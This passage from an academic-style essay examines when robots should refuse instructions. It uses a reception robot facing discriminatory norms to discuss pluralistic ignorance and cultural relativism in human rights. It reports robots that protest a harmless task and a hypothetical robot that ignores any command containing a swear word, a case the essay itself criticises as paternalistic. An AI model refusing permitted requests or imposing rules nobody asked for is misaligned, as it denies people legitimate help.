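Briggs and colleagues argue that robots should be able to refuse a request if they don't know how to carry it out, are physically unable to, have a more urgent task, have no obligation to the person asking, or would violate a norm by doing it. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a robot for another plank, and it tears one off the neighbour's fence. But they also say that what a robot should refuse on moral grounds depends on the culture. A robot that took its norms from the occupants might therefore refuse, on moral grounds, to serve the visitor.

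In a series of experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot knocked down the others when told to but protested about the red one, and showed distress if the participant insisted. It gave in after three repeated requests. Of the participants who chose the red tower while others were still standing, nearly all responded to the protest by switching to another tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped protesting. The effects were similar with a robot that didn't look human and with written protests.

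An experimenter secretly controlled the robot, so these results concern people's reactions, not a machine's moral judgment. The participants may also have felt sorry for the robot, and that pity would not be a reason to respect a visitor's rights. People care much less about a tower of cans than about a custom they have followed all their lives.

The robot's wording also matters. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 Americans recruited online watched videos of a robot teaching two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot replied with either a polite question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

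Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot clearly less after it. They found the polite question somewhat too mild for the wallet, but this did not clearly reduce their liking for the robot. So when a robot is unsure how serious a request is, a gentle response seems safer, at least if the aim is to be liked. But if the robot responds too gently to serious discrimination, the victims may like it less even if everyone else still likes it.

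Some questions have worse effects. If an occupant tells the reception robot to turn a visitor away and the robot sees two visitors, it might ask which one. The robot is only resolving an ambiguity, but its question implies that it will obey once it knows. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, found that such questions can weaken people's application of moral norms. In a video experiment with a control group, participants answered the same questions before and after watching. On two of those questions, the groups' changes differed by somewhere between about half and one and a half standard deviations, a moderate to very large effect. Jackson fixed the problem by having the robot consider whether a request is moral before asking what it means.

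*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) argues that robots that talk may influence human morality more than other technologies do, because people naturally see robots as moral agents. A change in survey answers just after people watch a video doesn't show that the influence lasts. But a reception robot may have hundreds of conversations a week, so even small effects could matter.

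People's prejudices also affect how they judge a refusal. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, found that people thought it more acceptable for a male-presenting robot to reject a command than for a female-presenting one. A reception robot with a woman's voice that refuses to put men first could therefore annoy people partly because of the same prejudice it is refusing to act on.

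### Robots that answer sexist abuse

Experiments on sexist abuse come closer to open opposition. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed videos to 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15. A robot called Sara, with a feminine face and voice, encouraged two young people to study robotics and said that the future was too important to be left to men. A male actor then insulted it. In the version for older pupils, he also said that girls should be in the kitchen. Each pupil saw one of three replies:

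- Refusal to engage: "I won't respond to that."
- Reasoned reply: the robot said he was wrong, because teams of men and women make better robots.
- Aggressive reply: the robot called him an idiot (or stupid, for younger pupils) and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot most credible when it gave a reason and least credible when it refused to engage. The type of reply made no significant difference to how credible boys found it. Boys who saw the reasoned reply agreed slightly less afterwards that girls find computer science harder, with the average falling from 1.66 to 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their interest in learning about robotics also fell, from 2.56 to 2.20. Among girls, whom the robot was trying to recruit, interest fell significantly only after the aggressive reply defending women, from 2.42 to 2.00.

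The change in boys' attitudes is weak evidence. The researchers compared answers to four questions before and after the video in six groups of pupils. With 24 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with adults from universities, 66 in the United States, 77 in Japan and 82 in Sweden. The reasoned reply again made the robot more credible than refusing to engage, with no sign that this depended on country or gender. The results for the aggressive reply were inconclusive. None of the replies noticeably affected participants' gender bias, so the adults did not show the change of mind seen in the boys.

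Of the 23 Americans who saw the robot refuse to engage, eight commented that it was trying to stay neutral or avoid an argument, and they had mixed feelings about that. One woman called the reply "a missed opportunity to advocate for women".

The participants also chose how the robot should respond to such behaviour in general, from four options that did not include a reasoned reply. Empathy without an apology was the most popular choice in all three countries. Empathy with an apology came second in Japan, where 29% of men and 24% of women chose it, but no women in Sweden or the United States did. Hitting back came second in those two countries and last in Japan. The groups differed in more than nationality, since the Americans were more often engineers and the Japanese participants watched Western actors with subtitles. Still, designers could plausibly decide that a robot should object to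 abuse and let local people decide how it should phrase the objection.

These results don't transfer easily to the office. Sara broke a norm that women should be polite and put up with insults, but most viewers probably agreed with its objection to the abuse. The researchers had written the script with the help of Swedish teachers. A reception robot that openly opposed "address the man first" would be contradicting 80 of the 100 people it works with, and these experiments show little about how they would react.

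### Paternalism

Coggins and Steinert raise the objection of paternalism against panels that choose norms for a robot, but it also applies to designers who make a robot oppose norms. A robot can pressure people into following standards they never accepted. Their mild example is a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, although adults are entitled to swear. They worry more about robots that stand in for authority figures, such as a medical robot that orders patients to lose weight.

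The objection relies on Mill's principle that people may live as they like as long as they don't harm others. The occupants who want the robot to turn visitors away can't appeal to that principle, because they would be harming the visitors. Since the harm falls on the visitors, preventing it isn't paternalistic, though it may be high-handed.

The greeting is less straightforward. The 14 women who said that the man should come first might ask why designers think they know better. Answering that equal treatment will be good for these women would be paternalistic. The designers can better justify equal treatment by appealing to the other 16 women, who didn't ask for the rule.

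The objection has more force against robots that try to change people's minds. Fossa asks which prejudices a robot may challenge, who should decide this, and how the robot can do so without manipulating anyone. Laws already condemn some kinds of discrimination, which gives designers a place to start, but people disagree about many others. Fossa suggests that the robot's influence should be transparent and not too intrusive. For instance, a notice in the lobby could explain that the robot greets people in no particular order because the operator wants to treat men and women equally. People who disagree could then argue with the operator, which they couldn't do if a designer had chosen the robot's voice to change their attitudes without telling them.

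Greeting both people together needs much less justification. It may influence the occupants over time, but so would any greeting, including the one they asked for.

### Policing norms

A robot has to watch people in order to correct them. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, want robots to call out serious violations, such as one team member verbally abusing another. But they worry about "norm policing", in which robots become surveillance machines or tools for state oppression.

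They propose a deliberately simple model of how strongly a robot should respond. The value of a reply A is its moral value plus its social value:

U(A) = Σ (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S_c|) − Σ I(Oᵢ, v) × F(v, A)

Both sums cover everyone who hears the reply, including the violator v. Sₐ is how serious the violation really is, Sᵢ is how serious listener i thinks it is, and S_c is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum therefore rewards correcting people's misconceptions. In the second sum, F is how much the reply embarrasses the violator, and I is how much the violator cares about looking good to each listener.

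Suppose an occupant tells the robot to turn a visitor away while a colleague listens. The real seriousness is 8, but both of them think it is 2. A rebuke conveys 8 and has an embarrassment value of 4, while a polite question conveys 4 and has an embarrassment value of 1. If I is 1 for both listeners:

- Rebuke: 2 × (6 − 0) − 2 × 4 = 4
- Polite question: 2 × (6 − 4) − 2 × 1 = 2

The robot should use the rebuke. But if I is 2, meaning the occupant cares twice as much about appearances, the rebuke scores −4 and the question scores 0. The robot would then be gentler with an occupant who cares more about appearances, although the visitor suffers the same wrong.

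The visitor barely affects the calculation, because defending someone who already knows how serious the insult is corrects no misconception and so adds nothing to the score. Wen and Williams recognise that a better model must treat victims separately, and that some victims don't want anyone to speak for them, because it can make them look helpless and take away their chance to respond themselves. They also note that some embarrassment might do the violator good, but warn against robots that look for opportunities to shame people in public.

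Refusing to take part in an unjust norm requires much less surveillance than enforcing a better one. To decline an instruction to exclude someone, the robot only has to understand the instruction. It doesn't need to listen to conversations by the lift, record who said what or report anyone to a manager. Designers could have it explain itself only to people who give it such an instruction or ask about its behaviour. That rule wouldn't cover abuse that happens in front of the robot, where a short objection seems justified because silence may look like approval. A visitor whom an occupant has just tried to exclude may simply want a badge and directions to the right floor, and the robot can provide both without commenting at length on what happened.

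## Whether a reported norm is one the community really holds

If 80 out of 100 people report a norm but many of them privately dislike it, a robot that refuses to follow it may be doing what most of the community wants, even though it looks defiant. The robot would then act the same way whether it aimed to defer to the community or to act justly.

Dale Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes a case that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport reported in 1931. Most white members of college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. These members wrongly believed that most of the others objected. A robot doorman that learned from the votes would have turned away people whom most members were willing to let in.

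### How an unpopular norm survives

In a group with pluralistic ignorance, people know their own doubts but can usually see only how others behave. They see others complying, conclude that the others approve, and comply too, which gives everyone else the same misleading evidence. Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, but Miller points out that those mistakes largely cancel out across a group, because people with different opinions err in different directions.

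People may even enforce a norm they dislike. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people do this to make their own compliance look sincere. In experiments with a wine tasting and an academic text, participants who had given in to group pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that onlookers often suspect this motive. A robot probably wouldn't, so if an occupant corrected it in front of colleagues for greeting a woman first, it would record that the occupant wants the norm followed, even if the occupant privately thinks the norm is silly.

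The people who speak up may also be unrepresentative. Miller cites research in prisons, where the guards and inmates with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves as spokesmen. As a result, each group thought its own members were more hostile to the other side than they really were. This is a problem for Malle and colleagues' proposal that a robot learn from trustworthy community representatives, since the people most eager to volunteer may be the norm's strongest supporters.

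In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a norm and the vast majority opposed it. The norm could not take over when everyone could observe everyone else, but it could take hold in one place and spread when people could observe only their immediate neighbours. Office workers who mostly talk to people on their own floor have a similarly limited view.

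### Segregation and student drinking

The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman analysed a 1968 survey in which white Americans gave their own opinion of racial segregation and estimated the opinions of other whites. About 18% favoured segregation, but 47% thought most whites did. *Barriers to the Racial Integration of Neighborhoods*, which reports a 1976 study of Detroit, lists this kind of ignorance about other people's views among the reasons segregation persisted there. An estate agent who overestimated white customers' prejudice had a business reason to keep black families out, whatever the agent's own views.

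Some of O'Gorman's respondents may have hidden their own prejudice while guessing accurately at other people's, which would produce similar figures. The same doubt applies to more recent research, because people can easily agree with pro-diversity statements in a survey without meaning it. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country’s Overall Support for Diversity* (2025) describes an experiment in which support for 15 such statements averaged 82%, while participants estimated it at 55%.

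In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, they rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7. Over a term, men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly thought existed, though women's did not. A community can therefore come to hold a norm that most of its members at first only imagined, so designers have reason to check whether members really hold a reported norm before installing a robot that acts on it.

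Telling people about the mistake can help. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had some new students discuss pluralistic ignorance and others discuss how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less than the others.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

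Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, although on average they knew about half the people in the room.

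The researchers checked for hidden opinions with a list experiment, as part of a national survey of about 1,500 men. In a list experiment, one randomly chosen group sees several statements on other topics, and another group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on any particular statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Support was 80% by this method and 82% when the researchers asked directly.

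In Riyadh, the researchers then told a random half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was the choice of 23% of the men who had not received the figure and 32% of those who had. Among men who had guessed too low, the share rose from 21% to 34%. The researchers phoned the men again three to five months later:

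| Husband's report | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had one | 7.4% | 9.4% (not a significant difference) |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

These figures come from the husbands themselves, and about a quarter of the original sample is missing from them. The study was also too small to detect a modest effect on employment. Still, the increase in applications is large for an intervention that gave only one true statistic. In a separate experiment, a survey company told some women who were looking for work that 82% of young married men supported women working. About 33% of these women chose a better-paid job outside the home over one they could do from home, compared with 18% of those who weren't told.

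The same data can also be read as a sign that private support for change may be weak. Although 87% of the Riyadh men approved of women working, most of those who had not been told this figure chose a $5 gift card over help finding their wives a job. Some of the wives may not have wanted one. But agreeing with a principle in private requires no sacrifice, so designers should not assume that everyone who rejects a norm in a survey will welcome its end.

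### Sixty countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most people agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but people underestimated how many agreed. The average error was about 21 percentage points, and was larger for men's views (29 points) than for women's (13). In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80% of men agreed, but people thought that most men did not.

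The errors can also go the other way. Half the respondents answered a different question, about whether governments and companies should give priority to women when hiring for leadership positions. In 20 countries people overestimated support for this. Canadians thought almost 70% of women were in favour, when fewer than half were. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to two tendencies: people overestimate how common minority views are, and they exaggerate the difference between men's and women's opinions. Either tendency can make a community seem more or less egalitarian than it is, so designers can't assume that its private opinions are more egalitarian than its reported norms.

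### Judging one's own culture

Outsiders may also see a culture's norms as more settled than insiders do. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in India could start eating while the food is hot or wait for the host to begin. Participants said what they would do and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. They agreed with each other least about situations set in their own country.

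Borah and colleagues suggest that people notice more variety within their own group and rely on simpler ideas about unfamiliar groups. If so, designers who write down another country's norms will tend to make them look more uniform than they are. A language model may not correct this mistake, because the models in the study could often pick the majority's answer but were poor at identifying which situations divided people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. A robot that relied on such a model might not detect when it needed to ask.

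Low agreement does not prove pluralistic ignorance, since people can disagree openly. What participants would do differed modestly from what they thought appropriate, and the direction varied by country. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought the norm did, while Americans and South Africans allowed themselves less. The situations were mostly matters of etiquette with only two possible answers, and a language model wrote the personal preferences. The study is therefore more relevant to greetings than to refusals of service.

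### Thirty-five reluctant occupants

Suppose 80 of a building's 100 occupants say they want the reception robot to address the man first, but 35 of the 80 say so only because they think people in the building expect it. If none of the other 20 privately supports the norm, only 45 of the 100 occupants do. If the 35 are 26 men and nine women, then 40 of the building's 70 men (57%) privately support the norm, but only five of its 30 women (17%) do.

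A robot that follows the reported norm makes it harder to discover whether people really hold it. If 40 mixed pairs arrive each day, the robot publicly demonstrates the norm 200 times in a working week. Someone starting to wonder whether anybody still cared about the norm would probably conclude that people do. Occupants who know the designers ran a survey may find the robot's behaviour especially convincing, because they will assume it reflects what their colleagues think.

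The designers could have found out by asking more questions. The results here are invented:

| Question | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How should the robot greet a man and a woman who arrive together? | Reported norm | 80 say "man first" |
| Leaving aside what others here expect, do you think the man should come first? | Endorsement | 45 say yes |
| How many of the 100 people here do you think would say yes to that? | Perceived endorsement | The average guess is 75 |
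| If people here stopped expecting it, would you still want the robot to do it? | Whether support depends on others' expectations | 42 say yes |
| Would you object if the robot greeted both people together? | How strongly people demand the norm | 12 say yes |

Pluralistic ignorance shows up as the difference between 45 and 75. Designers should look at both figures, not just at each person's gap between them. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of attitudes to paternity leave in Japan, describes a flaw in scores that record only the difference between a person's own view and their estimate of others' views. Someone who strongly favours leave and thinks others slightly favour it can get the same score as someone who is slightly against it and thinks others are strongly against it.

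The question about endorsement works only if people trust that their answers are anonymous, so the robot should not ask it aloud in the lobby. A list experiment would protect them better, but the building is too small for one. With two groups of 50, and answers that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be about 39 percentage points. The method better suits a supplier that wants to know about a whole city.

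Although only 45 people endorse the norm, "man first" may still be the most popular answer, because the other 55 could be divided between "woman first", "whoever is nearer" and not caring. A robot that always followed the most popular answer would then still greet the man first. Knowing that only 12 people would object to a joint greeting is more useful, because it gives the designers an alternative that most people in the building can accept.

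They could also publish the results and let the occupants reconsider, as the Saudi researchers did. This seems less paternalistic than having the robot campaign against the norm, since the occupants get accurate information about themselves and make up their own minds. But if the survey had found that 80 people sincerely endorsed the norm, publishing the result might strengthen it, and the women would learn that their colleagues really supported it.

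### Norms that people sincerely endorse

Many unjust norms do have real support. The United Nations Development Programme's Gender Social Norms Index (2023) uses seven questions from the World Values Survey and covers countries with about 85% of the world's population. Nearly nine in ten people gave at least one answer that the index counts as biased against women. Almost half thought men make better political leaders, and about a quarter thought a man can be justified in beating his wife. In the 2020 edition, 86% of women and 91% of men gave at least one biased answer.

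The headline figure overstates the problem somewhat. One biased answer out of seven is enough for a person to count as biased, and one of the questions is about abortion, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to thinking women inferior. The answers to the individual questions are more informative, and those about leadership and violence are hard to explain without bias against women. In the 60-country study, too, about 32% of women in Pakistan and 27% in Indonesia did not agree that women should be free to work outside the home.

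People's private opinions can also be worse than their public ones. In a list experiment published in 1997, James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens estimated that 42% of white people in the American South would be angry if a black family moved in next door, at a time when few white Americans said such things openly. Similarly, a survey of reported norms would miss the prejudice of occupants who tell the designers that everyone is welcome, but then instruct the robot to turn away members of a group they despise.

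### When the people a norm burdens support it

The five women who privately endorse "man first" mean what they say, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain their answers. Some philosophers would ask whether their preference is adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted it to poor or unjust conditions. Designers would need to look for different things depending on which of several accounts of adaptive preference they use.

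Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if an unconscious process has fitted it to what the person can get. He distinguishes this from character planning, in which people deliberately learn to be content with something they can't change. Two women could therefore give the same answer about the greeting even if only one of them has an adaptive preference. A survey question is unlikely to reveal the difference, because by definition people don't notice the process.

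Nussbaum's test is whether satisfying the preference would leave someone without one of the central capabilities. This is easier to apply than a test that requires reconstructing the woman's psychological history, but it depends on accepting Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is bad for the person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were also bad for their flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up in better conditions. But Khader objects to treating people with such preferences as unable to choose for themselves. A woman who lets her husband's family eat first may be keeping the goodwill of people she depends on, and that could be her best option. Outsiders therefore need to talk to her before they draw conclusions. By Khader's standard,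 liking an old-fashioned greeting would probably not be inappropriately adaptive, since it has little effect on anyone's basic flourishing.

Designers could easily misuse the idea that growing up with a custom can make people's answers about it unreliable, by deciding that women who disagree with them can't really mean it. In this case, discarding the answers of the five women who endorse the norm would only reduce support from 45 out of 100 (45%) to 40 out of 95 (42%). And if the women's answers are unreliable for this reason, it is hard to see why those of the 40 men who endorse the norm should count in full, since they have had a lifetime to get used to coming first.

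A trial would be more respectful. The robot could greet both people together for a month, and the designers could then ask everyone again. If several of the five women changed their minds, this would be weak evidence that they had supported the old greeting partly because they had never had an alternative. The evidence would be weak because people get used to most things, and a preference for the new greeting might be adaptive too.

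### What better measurement can settle

Better surveys can show whether people endorse a norm, who endorses it, and whether they are wrong about each other's views. In the greeting case, this could resolve most of the practical dispute, because a designer who wants to follow the community and one who wants equal treatment could both accept a joint greeting that only 12 occupants would mind.

A designer who wants to follow the community would first have to decide what following it means. Even with only 45 people approving of it, "man first" could be a social norm under Bicchieri's definition, though perhaps not under Brennan and colleagues'. Following what people endorse seems closer to what most defenders of deference care about. Walzer's argument, for example, is about respecting the meanings people share, so it would be strange to apply it to one that most of them only pretend to share.

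A survey of the occupants cannot show that a norm they sincerely endorse is just. 87% of the Saudi men privately supported women working outside the home, but women's claim to do so would have been just as strong if only 30% had. The men's opinions mattered because they affected how easily the norm could change.

The same is true of the refusal of service. Suppose 80 occupants report this norm too, but 35 of them privately reject it. A robot that follows majority endorsement would serve the despised visitors, since only 45 people really want to exclude them. But if six more occupants came to want them excluded, the robot would have to turn the visitors away, although nothing about the visitors or what they need would have changed.

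## Whether ethical limits export the developer's culture

Suppose all 100 occupants sincerely think the robot should greet the man first, but designers on another continent have it greet both people together. The occupants could complain that the designers have replaced one culture's manners with another's. The designers' supposed ethical limit might only be a custom from where they grew up.

### The 1947 statement

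The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) made a similar complaint about the United Nations' plan for a universal declaration of rights. In outline, it argues:

1. People absorb their values from the society they grow up in, usually without noticing.
2. They therefore tend to think their own way of life is the best.
3. Nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures.
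4. So the more a list of rights draws on one culture's moral code, the less it applies to humanity as a whole.

The statement adds a historical argument, which someone who rejects relativism could also accept. Most peoples are willing to tolerate other ways of life, but Europeans and Americans had the weapons, the commercial motives and the missionary religion to act on their disapproval of other cultures. Talk of the "white man's burden" then served to excuse economic exploitation and to deny millions of people control over their own affairs. Many of those who travelled abroad to uplift others were sincere, so designers can't answer the charge by pointing to their own good intentions.

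The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. People can argue about whether a practice is unjust without a scientific technique for ranking whole cultures, just as they argue about laws within one country. The American Anthropological Association also wanted a standard that counts people as free when they live as their society defines freedom. But when a society's members disagree, as the men and women in the office do, it isn't obvious whose definition should count.

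### Asian values

The dispute returned in the 1990s, when several Asian governments argued that their cultures valued order and discipline more than individual liberty. Sen (1997) describes and rejects this position in *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Singapore's foreign minister warned in 1993 that universalism could mask real diversity, and a Chinese spokesman said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, also defended authoritarian government as good for economic growth. Sen replies that statistical studies do not clearly support this claim, and that policies such as schooling and land reform explain East Asia's growth and did not require repression.

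Asian governments jointly adopted the World Conference on Human Rights' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration. They asked other countries to bear in mind national and regional differences and varied historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also opposed making development aid conditional on human rights.

But the Bangkok Declaration also calls human rights universal, says that no violation can be justified, and reaffirms a commitment to eliminate all forms of discrimination against women. It stresses the rights of ethnic and religious minorities too. Much of the complaint was about enforcement, particularly by Western governments that applied the standards selectively. The Asian governments did not claim that discrimination was an Asian value, so the declaration gives little support to an occupant who cites "Asian values"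 to defend turning away someone from an ethnic minority.

### The decolonial critique of AI

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) extend the historical argument to the present. They use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, including power over whose knowledge and values count. They borrow a distinction between metropoles, where power is concentrated, and peripheries, which have less power and contest the metropole's authority. They suggest that today's technology corporations could be described as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

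On this view, a limit can be objectionable even if its content is right. If a company in California decides how robots will behave in Nairobi, people in Nairobi have to live with rules they did not help write and cannot easily change.

The critique doesn't automatically favour the local majority, though. Mohamed and colleagues describe three approaches to decolonising knowledge. One is to reject imitation of the West and put local traditions at the centre. Another is to keep existing knowledge but make room for alternatives. The last is to ask whose interests science serves and who is left out, and to put the needs of marginalised people first. Centring local traditions might support the occupants who want to exclude the despised group, but putting marginalised people first would support the excluded visitors.

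Mohamed and colleagues also warn against reducing people's lives to oppositions such as "the West and the rest". The office's occupants may be peripheral to a foreign robotics company, but they have a great deal of power over someone waiting in their lobby for a badge.

### The visitor with a covered face

Coggins and Steinert's example of a European reception robot shows how easily one culture's habits can pass for neutral manners. They imagine a company that asks people who work in or study the service industry how a receptionist should behave. Most of them are Christian or irreligious western Europeans, who expect visitors to take off sunglasses or scarves that cover their faces. The robot therefore politely asks every visitor to do so.

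Coggins and Steinert say that women who wear a hijab would have reason to object. But a hijab normally covers the hair and neck and leaves the face visible, so the robot would have no reason to ask a woman to take it off. The niqab covers the face, but far fewer women wear it.

No ethical limit caused this cultural bias. The company consulted people with relevant local experience, and the robot follows the norm they reported. Deference therefore also imposes a culture, in this case the majority's on a minority. A limit that forbids giving people worse service because of their group would let the visitor keep her niqab on and still get a badge.

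An ethical limit can also be used against the women it is meant to protect. A designer might think that the niqab marks women as inferior, and conclude that a robot committed to equality should ask a woman to remove hers. France banned face coverings in public places in 2010, partly on similar grounds. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, accepting that a state may protect the conditions for "living together". The court rejected the argument from gender equality because women such as the applicant defended the practice. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, found that France had violated the rights of two women it had fined for wearing the niqab.

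Both bodies were applying guarantees of religious freedom, so people who agree on a list of rights can still interpret it according to their own customs. Designers can reduce this risk by applying limits only to the robot's own actions. For example, a robot can serve a woman in a niqab without taking a position on her status, whatever one thinks of the garment, but it would be enforcing a dress code if it told her to uncover her face.

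### Who wrote the Universal Declaration

Defenders of human rights often reply that the Universal Declaration was not a purely Western text. Its drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile. Hansa Mehta of India is generally credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. The final vote in 1948 was 48 in favour and none against, with Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six communist states abstaining.

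This answers the claim that Westerners wrote the declaration alone, but it is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. Chang and Malik had both studied at American universities, and no delegate could speak for a whole civilisation. The same difficulty affects an earlier list of rights, the American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945). Its title page credits a committee "representing principal cultures of the world", but the Institute appointed that committee.

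The origin of a rule doesn't determine whether it is justified. Even if everyone who drafted a ban on torture had come from Paris or Boston, someone in Jakarta could still have a right to be free from torture.

### Sen on Asian traditions

Sen thinks the contrast between Asian and Western values is mistaken. About 60% of the world's people lived in Asia when he gave his lecture, and he doubts that any values unite them and distinguish them from everyone else. The idea that everyone is entitled to individual liberty is also fairly recent in the West. To trace its history, Sen separates the view that freedom is valuable from the view that everyone should have it. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves. Kautilya, an Indian writer on government at about the same time, also valued freedom for the upper classes and accepted slavery.

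Sen finds broader tolerance in other Asian sources. In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka called in his inscriptions for respect towards other people's sects, and he extended his tolerance to the tribal "forest people". In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should be interfered with on account of religion. Akbar was not consistently liberal, since he also wanted to force a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover to return to her father.

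Sen only needs to show that arguments for freedom and tolerance have a long history in Asia, so that nobody can dismiss them as foreign. He can do that even though an opponent could list as many Asian rulers who persecuted people, and even though imperial decrees reveal little about what ordinary subjects believed. But his list doesn't show that most people in any Asian country today would accept a particular limit on a robot.

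Sen also argues, without relying on history, that the people whose rights are in dispute are themselves Asian, and that Western governments' crimes and hypocrisy don't weaken their claims. Similarly, a visitor's claim to enter the office isn't weakened by the fact that the robot's designer lives abroad. Sen adds that foreigners don't need a repressive government's permission to help people whose liberties it violates, though he thinks constant intervention would be ineffective and unsettling.

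### The anthropologists' change of position

In 1999, members of the American Anthropological Association voted to adopt a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its "base line" and includes the convention on discrimination against women in its working definition of human rights. The association now considers itself obliged to protest if a culture denies its own members or other people the opportunity to realise their humanity.

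The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains how this came about. After the Cold War, more anthropologists combined research with activism, often in defence of indigenous peoples under threat. The 1947 statement had opposed universal rights partly to protect colonised and minority groups, but half a century later anthropologists were invoking rights to protect similar groups. The 2020 statement also notes that the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 statement in a personal capacity, although it appeared under the executive board's name.

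Anthropologists can't establish by vote that human rights are universal, and they still have their earlier worry about power. The 2020 text calls previous attempts to define human rights culture-bound and holds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another. But anthropologists have given up the idea that a society's own definition of freedom settles how it may treat its members. A robot company could accept both points by keeping a limit on discrimination while letting people in each country help decide what counts as discriminatory there.

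### Local critics and the charge of Westernisation

The philosopher Uma Narayan considers the charge from the position of people who criticise their own culture. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), she describes how opponents dismiss feminists in India and other formerly colonised countries as Westernised. She replies that her own feminism began at home, before she had read any Western theory, when she saw how her mother suffered in the family. Her mother had complained about this for years, though she later wanted her daughter to conform.

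Narayan points out that people apply the label "Western" selectively. Hindu nationalists called feminism a Western import while using television to spread their own message. Communities adopt foreign things all the time, and their most influential members usually decide which ones count as a betrayal of tradition.

Other Asian critics made similar complaints about their governments. *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) calls theories of "Asian Values" a thin disguise for authoritarianism and says that states denounced their citizens' rights as foreign ideas. According to HURIGHTS Osaka's *Overview*, human-rights groups met in Bangkok alongside the governments in 1993, when activists feared that the governments would insist on an Asian version of human rights. Green Left's *Human rights* reports that Asian organisations issued their own statement denying that international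 solidarity encroached on national sovereignty.

Designers who defer to "the culture" may therefore be taking one side in an argument its members are already having. If some of the women in the office object to coming second, calling their objection Western doesn't answer it. Local critics can be mistaken too, and some speak for very few people. Their existence shows that a limit has support inside the community, but not that the limit is right.

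### Whether less Western models violate more rights

Language models now control many robots, and their training data overrepresent people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) warn that a model given a wider range of cultural influences in the hope of making it fairer may also be more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs.

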